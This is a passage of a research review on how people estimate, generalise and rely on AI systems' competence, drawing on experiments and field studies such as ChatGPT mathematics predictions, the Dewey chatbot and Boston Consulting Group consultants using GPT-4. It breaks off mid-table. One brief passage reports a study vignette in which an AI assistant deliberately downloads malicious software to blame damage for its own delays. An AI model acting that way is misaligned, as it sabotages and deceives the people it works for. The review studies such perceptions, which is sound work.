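Vafa and colleagues accounted for the harm of wrong answers when they scored eight language models. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, a sensible user gives the system a question only when she thinks its chance of success is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. In their scoring, a person who estimates the system's chance of success as *b* earns *b* points if it succeeds and α(1 − *b*) points if it fails. They then scaled the total to lie between 0 and 1.

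| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which does the most harm when mistakes have serious consequences.

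The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. The beliefs behind the scores came from a fitted model rather than directly from participants. BERT predicted whether a belief would change, and the new value came from survey averages. The gap between the best and worst models at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it may be due to chance. A second scoring method gave a similar pattern, but it used the same fitted beliefs.

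The 99% scores also depend almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, the other 20% of questions carry 96% of the weight. A score of about 0.38 therefore means that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it failed, and this was roughly true of every model in the table. GPT-4 failed fewer questions than the others, but the scaling removes this advantage.

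Even the 50% scores are little evidence that people could tell which questions a model would get right. If people gave every question a 60% chance of being answered correctly, a model with 40% accuracy would score 0.48 and one with 80% accuracy would score 0.56, which covers most of the range in the table. All eight models are several generations old, and newer ones would have different scores, but the argument about chosen questions applies to any system whose abilities people misjudge.

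### Expecting AI to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux tested directly whether people project human difficulty onto AI. To measure how hard questions were for people, they took 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and had an average of about 42 adults answer each one. They then gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how many people failed a question did not help predict whether ChatGPT would.

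Next, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on ten questions each, while 222 others predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. Participants first answered each question themselves, and accurate predictions improved their chance of a bonus. When a question was 10 percentage points harder for humans, participants lowered their estimates of success by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT.

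The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly its actual accuracy. But people expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and only 65% of the hardest. An overseer with these beliefs would trust the system to the right degree overall but misjudge which answers to check. She might not check some at all, since 43% of the predictions for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a person.

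A general belief that machines are good at mathematics could explain much of why the slope was smaller for ChatGPT. Among those who predicted a person's results, the most optimistic tenth had nearly the same slope as the people predicting ChatGPT's. The smaller slope therefore doesn't show that people only half projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT.

The experiment may also overstate how much people normally think about difficulty, because participants had just tried each question themselves. Their assumption that the AI would struggle with questions people find hard would also have been more accurate for some later models. In the study of Korean examination questions, human difficulty modestly predicted the models' errors, whereas it did not predict ChatGPT 3.5's errors on the questions in this experiment.

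People also expect AI to share their preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on a user's behalf. In one task, participants gave a stranger an average of 27 out of 100 tokens. They predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine tasks, the average prediction was far closer to participants' own choices than to GPT-4o's.

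Participants also tended to expect GPT-4o to choose as they had. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. This tendency was nearly as strong as in a second group, who predicted other people's choices, and was no weaker among people who used AI often.

These tasks had no right answers, and participants saw none of GPT-4o's choices beforehand, so the study concerns what people believe about AI before they have evidence about a particular system. GPT-4o was instructed to act for a human user, so participants could reasonably expect it to choose as a human would. Still, the results fit Dreyfuss and Raux's account, in which people who know little about an AI system fall back on what they know about people. If they do the same when judging competence, a manager who finds deposit calculations easy will expect more of the system than a colleague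 who dreads them.

He and colleagues also use a mathematical model to show how improving an AI system can harm a user with such beliefs. Suppose a user who makes a quick decision herself misses her ideal choice by 10 tokens. The AI system misses it by 21, but she notices only half of that, so she thinks it misses by 10.5 and decides for herself. An improved system misses by 19, which she thinks is 9.5, so she lets it decide and ends up 19 tokens from her ideal instead of 10. As in the calculus example, the better system does more harm because she misjudges when to use it.

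### Easy failures and hard successes

Before chatbots, researchers had already noticed that failing an easy task can be especially damaging to trust. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson gave people an automated target-detection aid that made mistakes either on easy cases or only on difficult ones. People who saw mistakes on easy cases trusted the aid less on difficult cases and disagreed with it more, which made their performance worse. It made little difference whether the aid had missed a target or reported one that wasn't there.

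Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern with ChatGPT. In this part of their experiment, 809 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard question, saw whether it had solved another question, and then estimated again. The other question was either very easy or very hard for people. As the ability model predicts, a success raised people's estimates more if the other question was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy.

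Their regression results imply that success on a hard question raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Among the 231 people who judged a person instead, these differences were about 16 and 11 points.

Difficulty may have made less difference after a failure because people give more weight to answers on questions like the one they are predicting. As Dreyfuss and Raux point out, that question was always hard. A success on another hard question is strong evidence of ability, and the question is also similar to the one being predicted. A failure on an easy question is strong evidence of low ability, but people may give it less weight because the question is dissimilar. An experiment in which people also predicted answers to easy questions could separate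 the effects of difficulty and similarity, because similarity would make a failure on an easy question count for more when the question being predicted is also easy.

How the examples were chosen also affects what people can infer from them. More than half of these participants saw ChatGPT fail, although it had failed only 18% of the questions, because the researchers drew on separate lists of its failures and successes. A participant who thought her example was random had good reason to lower her estimate. If she had known that the researchers deliberately chose a failure, she would have learned only that ChatGPT sometimes fails. The same is true for the lettings manager when a colleague forwards her the system's silliest mistake of the week.

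The effect was much less clear when people saw more results. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

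The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But whether the tool had failed easy or hard diagrams made little difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a gap that could well be due to chance. In a questionnaire, people's general expectations of AI did fall somewhat more after easy errors. In an exploratory analysis, five easy errors also lowered bids more than five hard ones among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI.

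The simplest ability model predicts that the two groups will bid about the same. Everyone saw attempts at the same ten diagrams, so the people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones.

| Observed results | Probability for the strong agent | Probability for the weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task, solves the hard one | 6% | 6% |
| Solves the easy task, fails the hard one | 44% | 44% |

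Neither combination favours one agent over the other. In this model, for a fixed set of tasks, only the number of successes is evidence about ability. Failing an easy task is a bad sign on its own, but succeeding at a hard one offsets it.

The first combination is unlikely for either agent, however. If the manager keeps seeing her system fail easy jobs and succeed at hard ones, she should start to doubt that its performance depends on how hard a job is for people. She might then expect less of it on easy jobs and more on hard ones. Some participants may have reasoned this way, but their average bid over all the new diagrams wouldn't show it, because lower bids on the simple diagrams and higher bids on the complex ones would cancel out.

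### All-or-nothing adoption

An overseer who uses a system for months will see far more than ten results, but Dreyfuss and Raux show that she may still not correct her mistakes if she fully projects human difficulty onto the system. In their model, she learns about the system only from the tasks she gives it, and she never questions her assumption that ability and human difficulty determine success.

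In the experiment they built to test this, people solved 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy is therefore to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. But an overseer who projects human difficulty won't stay with that policy:

- If she uses the AI only for hard questions, she sees it do far better than people. She concludes that it has more ability than they do, which on the logistic formula means that it should solve about 96% of the easy questions. She therefore gives it those too.
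- If she uses it only for easy questions, she sees it do worse than people. She concludes that it has less ability, and stops using it.
- If she uses it for everything, she sees it solve 66% of both kinds. The level of ability that best fits these results predicts 90% on easy questions and 42% on hard ones. Both predictions are wrong, but they are higher than the figures for people, so she continues to use it for everything.
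- If she uses it for nothing, she sees no results that could change her mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, apart from exact ties, dividing the work with the AI is never stable for such an overseer. A policy is stable, or a Berk-Nash equilibrium, if it looks best to her under the beliefs that best fit the results it produces. Using the AI for nothing is always stable, and using it for everything is stable if it does well enough across the two kinds of task. If the AI gradually improves, she starts using it too late and then uses it for too much.

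The researchers expected projection to be stronger when an AI system seems more human. To test this, they introduced one group of 59 people to "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Another group of 58 was shown the same AI, described as a "black box". Each person decided 60 times whether to give a question to a person or to the AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Half the questions were easy and half were hard. At the end, they chose who should answer ten more questions of each kind.

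In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the remaining questions, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The Morgan group was also less likely to divide the work in the best way (55%, compared with 73%). Since more than half of the Morgan group still did so, complete projection was probably uncommon even there.

These groups were small, and the difference in over-adoption is about 20 people against 9. In an earlier sample of 309 people, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but no more people made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those people had misjudged which questions were harder for humans, so they told the second sample which questions were grade-school level and which were high-school level. The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers accounted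 for this.

Giving the AI every question was a fairly small mistake. It would produce an average of 13.2 correct answers over the last 20 questions, compared with 14.4 for the best division. People could also easily make this mistake without any projection. If someone gave 15 of the easy questions to the AI and 15 to people, the AI would do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time by chance alone. Such chance results probably account for some of the over-adoption in both groups.

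An overseer can avoid all-or-nothing judgments by keeping a separate record for each kind of task. She can then see, without a theory of ability, that the AI solves 66% of the easy questions and people solve 78%. But she first has to sort the tasks into the right kinds. Participants in the experiment could tell the kinds apart because easy questions had a blue border and hard ones a green border, but requests in an office aren't labeled this way.

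### Judging from several different results

Similarity and perceived difficulty both seem to influence what people conclude from an AI system's results. It is less clear whether typicality and diversity do. There appears to be no experiment in which researchers showed people several results from a language model and varied how typical those results were or how much they differed from one another.

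Vafa and colleagues showed people one answer at a time. They left inferences from several answers for future work, but suggest that Bayes's rule could, under certain assumptions, predict the combined effect from the effects of single answers. The easiest assumption is that each answer is separate evidence, but this would rule out a diversity effect.

Suppose the manager gives the system a 60% chance of getting the deposit right, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that seeing a correct invoice multiplies those odds by 1.5, and that seeing a correct explanation of a notice-period clause does the same. If she sees one of each, her estimate rises to 77%. If she treats each example as separate evidence, two correct invoices would also raise it to 77%, even if the second was almost a copy of the first. If people take the variety of examples into account, the second invoice will add less than the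 clause. Researchers would have to show people both combinations to find out whether they do.

Vafa and colleagues have published their survey data. Other researchers could use it for a first test of whether seeing a single answer to a typical question changes people's expectations about the rest of the task more than seeing a single answer to an unusual one.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people eight results at a time, each a success or a failure, and asked whether they would count on the next result being a success. The sequences differed only in the number and order of successes. Everyone saw the same sequences, but some people read that they came from an AI model's stock-market predictions, some from a human forecaster's, and some from rolls of dice.

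A higher share of past successes influenced people's answers most when the source was a human, less when it was an AI model, and least when it was dice. People expected streaks in the dice rolls to reverse, but they reacted to the AI model's streaks much as they did to the human forecaster's. An overseer may therefore learn somewhat less from an AI system's overall record than from the same record by a person. But every result in a sequence was of the same kind, so the experiment can't show whether she would learn more from a varied record.

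The closest thing to a test of diverse examples is *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019). The researchers trained video game agents with different strengths and weaknesses, then showed people short clips of each one playing. Clips of only good moments or only bad ones could give people the wrong expectations. Clips of both common and rare situations helped them judge an agent's general ability correctly.

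This supports showing overseers a varied set of results, but it isn't evidence of a diversity effect in the psychologists' sense. Sequeira and Gervasio measured whether people judged the agents accurately, whereas the animal experiments measured how far people generalised. Varied successes could make an overseer more confident about a new task without making her predictions about it more accurate.

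The animal results may not carry over unchanged to predictions about AI systems. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) notes that the diversity effect may depend more on context than many other effects do, even with ordinary categories. The effect also seems to require a developed idea of the wider category, which Susan Carey's six-year-olds lacked for animals. Many adults may have an equally undeveloped idea of which tasks belong together for an AI system.

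A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could show one group a system totalling two invoices correctly, and show another group the system correctly totalling one invoice and summarising one letter. Both groups would then predict whether it would get the deposit right. The researchers would need to choose an invoice and a letter that people found equally hard. Otherwise, people who assume an ability model might respond to the difference in difficulty, and the result would look like an effect of diversity.

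## Experiments on carrying a judgement to other tasks and other AI systems

Offices usually use an AI system for more than one kind of job, and many use more than one system. Once the lettings manager has decided that her system is good with invoices, that opinion may affect what she expects when she first gives it a lease to check, and what she expects of a different system the firm buys next year. Both are examples of carry-over, in which a judgement formed on one task, or about one system, sets expectations for another.

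### One partner, four subjects

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 American online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and their partner had each got right. The partner was another person for some participants and an AI system for others. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the human partners in each subject.

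A third of the participants saw no scores, so their estimates show what they believed beforehand. On average, they expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12 and an AI partner to beat them by 3.0. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they expected a human partner to have done badly too, but they predicted about the same score for an AI partner regardless of how well they thought they had done. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants likewise relied less on how hard a task is for humans when judging ChatGPT than when judging a person.

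The other participants saw their own score and their partner's after every set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, they rated an accurate AI partner about 0.6 questions higher than a similarly accurate person. The gap was about 0.2 for inaccurate partners.

These participants also expected an AI partner's abilities in the four subjects to rise and fall together, much more than they expected this of a person. This was clearest among people with an inaccurate AI partner. After the first round, in which they saw one set from each subject, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four, even though on average they had been underrating the AI in mathematics and video games and should have raised their estimates there. A manager who reasoned this way would lower their estimate of a system's arithmetic after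 seeing it write some poor letters, even if it had also done some sums better than expected.

Participants didn't treat the AI as having a single ability, however. A statistical model that gave the AI a separate ability in each subject predicted participants' estimates better than a model that gave it only one. Some of the correlation between subjects may have come from differences between participants. If some people think AI is good at everything and others think it is bad at everything, their estimates will correlate across subjects even if nobody reasons from one subject to another. Such differences can't easily explain why estimates fell in subjects where the AI had done better than expected.

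### One system, three tasks in a row

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what happens when people move from one task to another with the same system. They gave 240 American adults an AI assistant with pre-written answers. It was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in random order. On each trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

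Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. Some of this link could come from personality rather than carry-over. Participants who generally trusted automation started each task with higher estimates, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point trust scale, and they may have ended each task with higher estimates too. The main analysis allowed for lasting differences between people, but the researchers' extra checks on this result covered AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking, not general trust in automation.

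The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting belief on the next one, which is better evidence that experience carried over. The order of the tasks was random, so personality can't explain this. Actual accuracy no longer helped predict the starting belief once the analysis included what people believed at the end of the previous task. People apparently carried over their impression of the AI, whether or not it matched the AI's actual accuracy.

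Biswas and colleagues also measured how quickly people learned within a task. Before the first trial, they asked each participant what she would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what she would believe if it was wrong. Suppose she now puts its accuracy at 60%, and says that a correct answer would raise this to 64% and a wrong one would lower it to 54%. Her answers imply that her starting belief has the same weight as nine earlier results. From then on, Bayes's rule fixes the size of each change:

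change in belief = (result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

Here the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n*₀ is the weight of the starting belief (nine here), and *t* is the number of results so far, including the latest. The first correct answer should therefore raise her belief by 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points.

On average, participants' beliefs changed only about half as much as the rule required. Many answers to the hypothetical questions failed basic checks, for example because people said a correct answer would make them think less of the AI. The strictest analysis dropped these answers, leaving 3,430 changes of belief. Some of the remaining answers may still have been careless, which would make people look slower to learn than they were.

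When people learn slowly, a judgement wrongly carried over from one task to another lasts longer. Suppose the manager's good opinion of the system's invoices makes her start out 12 points too optimistic about deposits, and her starting belief carries as much weight as nine examples. After ten deposit calculations, updating by Bayes's rule would reduce her error to about 6 points on average. If she revises her estimate only half as much, her error will still be about 9 points.

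In this experiment, though, carry-over probably changed few decisions. If two people finished a task with beliefs 40 points apart, they would start the next about 12 points apart. The researchers estimate that this difference would raise the chance of letting the AI answer from 50% to about 55%.

### From one AI system to another

People also carry judgements between systems that have no known connection. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, which found that people generalise an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise a person's failure to other people. One study used a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another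 algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky.

The table gives average ratings from three of the studies, on a scale where 7 means that an error is likely.

| What people read about | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in home care | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| False accusations of benefit fraud (technology workers only) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Wrong unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
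| Wrong unemployment benefits, with a note that the algorithms or people doing this work have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. The same kind of belief led students to generalise so far from one sample of floridium. In one study, 502 people rated algorithms that calculate benefits as more similar to one another than people who do this work (5.60 against 4.46). These ratings statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in how far people generalised. People who knew more about AI generalised just as far as those who knew less.

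The last two rows of the table support this explanation. When people read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, and that the algorithms therefore had little in common, they no longer expected another algorithm to fail much more often than another person. This result also suggests that the higher ratings for algorithms did not come only from distrust people already had. The design left that possibility open because everyone in these studies read about a failure, but prior distrust alone should have produced the same difference whether or not people read about the contractors.

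The effect also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. The average rating was then 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone and 4.60 for a person. Longoni and colleagues think participants no longer saw the system as part of a group of similar machines. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's errors. If so, they were relying on an overseer's ability to spot mistakes, which is often poor.

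This carry-over could also do harm outside the laboratory. One group of participants read about an algorithm's failure and was asked about applying for benefits they needed if their own state used an algorithm. Another group read the same story about a person and was asked the same question about a state that used a person. The first group said they would be less likely to apply. All of these studies were about failures, but if people do think AI systems are alike, they should also generalise successes too far. A manager who is pleased with one product would then be too quick to trust the next.

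In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), people used several algorithms on different tasks, which is closer to an overseer's experience than reading the news. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly. This seems to be because the poor performance lowered their confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

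*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports a related pair of experiments on morality. Some participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work so that it could blame the damage for its own delays. Others read about an assistant that had followed the normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave badly.

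In the first experiment, with 720 people, the misconduct raised ratings of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. When the assistant was human, the misconduct raised ratings of personal assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between these two increases could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Ratings of AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while ratings of humans hardly changed (4.05 to 4.15).

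Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. But people also know far more humans than AI systems. Suppose someone has met 1,000 people and 10 AI systems, and a tenth of each have behaved badly. Meeting one more that behaves badly raises the share from 10% to 18% for AI systems, but only to 10.1% for people. This person applies the same standard to both, and the increases differ because they had already met many more people than AI systems.

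These results may not apply to competence. Reeder and Brewer proposed that people take a single dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character, but don't take a single mistake as strong evidence of incompetence.

### When is carry-over reasonable?

Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would reset her beliefs for each new task, because a multipurpose system may be much better at some tasks than at others. Such differences justify resetting only if her experience with invoices is no guide at all to how the system will do with deposits.

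How much she should carry over depends on the systems that, as far as she knows, she might be using. Let *r* be the correlation, across those systems, between accuracy on the old task and accuracy on the new one. If accuracy varies by about the same amount on both tasks, and the relationship is roughly a straight line, then

change in estimate for the new task = r × (change in estimate for the old task)

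If the manager first expected 70% accuracy on both jobs and now thinks the system gets 90% of invoices right, her estimate for deposits should depend on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation between the two tasks | Estimate for deposits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.35 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 84% |
| 1 | 90% |

A complete reset is right only in the first row. Biswas and colleagues' participants carried over 3 to 4 points for every 10, which would be about right if the correlation were between 0.3 and 0.4. That seems a modest assumption about two tasks done by the same system, unless one already knows a good deal about the system.

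Carry-over misled people in that experiment, but only because of how the researchers had set the accuracies. Each participant met the 30%, 60% and 90% tasks once, so the task after the 90% one had an average accuracy of 45%, and the task after the 30% one averaged 75%. Someone who knew this would have expected less after a good run. The participants didn't know it, and there is no reason to think that office tasks follow such a pattern.

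The trivia experiment has a similar problem. Kelly and colleagues describe people's belief in a unified AI as a bias, because the AI partners' scores were no more closely related across subjects than the human partners' scores. But the researchers had matched the AI partners to the human ones and picked the language models separately for each subject, so a participant's "AI partner" could have been one model for art history and another for mathematics. People were wrong about these partners, but the experiment can't show whether they would be wrong about a real system.

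The case for carrying a judgement over to other tasks is strongest if a single underlying quantity, called a common factor, accounts for much of the difference between models' scores on many benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark would then tend to do well on others. Differences between generations probably produce some of this pattern. By METR's measure, for example, Mythos can handle far longer tasks than GPT-4 could. If the manager had no idea whether her system was as weak as GPT-4 or as strong as Mythos, she could learn a lot about how it would do on other jobs from how it handled a few difficult invoices.

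Usually she knows more than that, which makes carry-over less useful. Suppose a system's accuracy on any task has two parts, a general part that is the same for every task and a specific part that differs from task to task. If the specific parts are unrelated and vary equally on both tasks, the correlation between the tasks is

r = (variance of the general part) / (variance of the general part + variance of the specific part)

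Suppose the standard deviation across all the systems of the past few years is 15 percentage points for the general part and 5 for the specific part. The correlation is then 225/250, or 0.9. The general part may vary much less among this year's leading systems. If its standard deviation is 2.5 points and the specific part's is still 5, the correlation falls to 6.25/31.25, or 0.2.

| Standard deviation of the general part | Correlation between two tasks | Points to carry over for every 10 |
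|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 2 |

A common factor can therefore be very strong across old and new models but weak among the products an office would consider. If the manager already knows that she has a leading model, most of what she can learn from its work on invoices will apply only to that task.

Benchmarks can also make a system look more consistent than it is. Each score is an average over many questions, so unusual results on individual questions tend to cancel out. Two averages can be closely correlated even when success on one question is a poor guide to success on another, as with Llama-2's two footballer puzzles. The manager can more safely carry over an opinion about a broad range of work than use it to predict the result for a particular deposit.

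Whether a judgement about one AI system holds for another depends on what the two systems share. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to be alike, because agencies either build their own or hire different contractors. That is a good reason to doubt that a fault in one state's benefit calculator will appear in another's. The argument is weaker for products that use general-purpose language models, because two companies can use the same model.

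Suppose the firm's letter-writing tool keeps miscounting notice periods because of a flaw in its underlying model, and one in ten other models has the same flaw. The manager is considering a second product and thinks there is a 50% chance that it runs on the same model. The chance that the second product's model has the flaw is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. If the supplier tells her that it runs on a different model, the chance falls to 10%. If it runs on the same model, that model certainly has the flaw, although the product may avoid the mistake by using a separate date calculator.

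One in ten could be too low, because models from different companies also share errors, as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on science questions. A manager can reasonably assume that a rival product will have some of the same weaknesses, even if she knows that it runs on a different model.

Whether a result carries over to another product also depends on its cause. If the letter-writing tool quoted the wrong rent because someone had uploaded last year's rent list, its failure is no evidence against a second product that runs on the same model. Similarly, a success may depend on something that only the first product has, such as access to the firm's leases, so the second product could fail at the same job.

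## Field studies of people relying on AI systems

Most participants in these experiments were paid a small amount to judge a system they would never need again, which is usual in research on the subject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 studies of how people rely on AI when they make decisions. Of these, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about a third only simulated the AI. People might judge a system more carefully when the work is their own, or when they have used it for months. A few studies come closer to those conditions, though most of them recorded what people did with a system rather than what they expected of it.

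### Errors that no person would make

Dewey is a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. When Dreyfuss and Raux studied it, it had a library of questions with answers that people had checked. When a parent asked a question, Dewey looked for the closest question in the library and, if the match was good enough, showed the stored answer. The advice was therefore sound, but it sometimes answered a question the parent hadn't asked.

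Some of these mistakes look much stranger than others. Suppose two parents ask which brand of car seat to buy. One is told whether to put the seat in the front or the back, and the other gets advice on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps them choose a brand, but a person might easily misunderstand the question in the first way and could hardly do so in the second.

To find real examples, Dreyfuss and Raux labelled about 2,200 of Dewey's conversations by hand. They looked for pairs in which two parents asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. Other parents then rated how useful each answer was, and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. This left five pairs in which both answers were equally useless but one was a much more reasonable mistake.

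In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents recruited online each read five real conversations. The first three had good answers and were the same for everyone. The last two had failures, with 451 participants seeing the more reasonable mistakes and 454 seeing the less reasonable ones. After each conversation, participants estimated how likely Dewey was to answer a random parenting question correctly and rated how much they trusted it.

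Estimated accuracy and trust both fell after the mistakes, but the drops were 80% and 75% larger, respectively, in the group that saw strange mistakes than in the group that saw reasonable ones. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey at least one question.

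Those last percentages come to about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on later use is very uncertain. The choice of link is firmer evidence. The participants weren't Dewey's regular users and were reading other people's questions. But they were the kind of people Dewey was built for, and the study measured both their beliefs and their behaviour, which field studies seldom do.

The result looks like a version of the easy-failure effect from the mathematics experiments. A person can easily tell that a question is about car seats and not baby food, and Dewey had failed to do so. Dreyfuss and Raux think people projected their own sense of which texts are similar onto Dewey, whose matching score measured similarity differently. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes turned people away from a good tool.

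It is less clear that the participants reasoned badly. They didn't know how Dewey worked, and a bizarre match could well indicate a poor matching method, which would also fail more often. To show that the inference is unsound in general, researchers would have to compare many chatbots and check whether those that make stranger mistakes also make more of them.

The lettings manager will face the same problem. Suppose a tenant asks when he will get his deposit back, and the firm's system explains how to report a broken boiler. She will probably think less of the system than if it had explained how landlords calculate deductions. Either answer counts as one failure in an estimate of how often the system misunderstands tenants. The boiler answer may even do less harm, because the tenant will see at once that it is wrong.

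### Consultants and a task that GPT-4 got wrong

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with the Boston Consulting Group to run the best-known field experiment on professionals. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) dates the paper's first version to September 2023 and its journal publication to March 2026. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, so the results are very weak evidence of what AI can do now, but they are still useful evidence of what professionals do with a system that handles some of their work well and some badly.

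The researchers and the firm designed two sets of tasks that resembled the consultants' normal work. The researchers meant them to be about equally complex. In one, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. Earlier tests had shown that GPT-4 could do this well from simple instructions. In the other, 373 different consultants advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and the material.

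Some consultants in each set worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 along with a short guide to using it.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of work (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brands: coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brands: average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

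GPT-4 helped consultants a great deal on the shoe task but made them less accurate on the brand task, where those who also had the guide were wrong two and a half times as often as those without AI. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the recommendations of consultants with GPT-4 as more coherent, even when comparing only consultants who were wrong. A partner at the firm who read only the finished reports would have had trouble telling which to believe.

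The experiment can't show whether the consultants had seen GPT-4 succeed at similar work and generalised too far. Nobody did both sets of tasks, so no consultant went from a success with the shoe to a failure with the brands. The main measures also assessed the consultants' work, not how likely they thought GPT-4 was to be right. Some may have expected it to be good at business analysis. Others may have had no particular expectation but found its answer convincing. Others may just have wanted to finish sooner, although poor work could cost them part of their bonus. The researchers could have separated the first explanation from the other two by asking for a prediction before showing GPT-4's answer.

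The size of the loss also depends on the design, because the researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. The falls of 14 and 24 percentage points don't measure how often consultants would meet such a task in an ordinary week.

Professionals can fail to benefit from an AI even when it is good at the task. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists received high-quality AI predictions about their cases. Their diagnoses became no more accurate because, although they knew how to read scans, they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

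### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly decided whether to allow AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

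For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results were equivalent to these:

| Estimate or measurement | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
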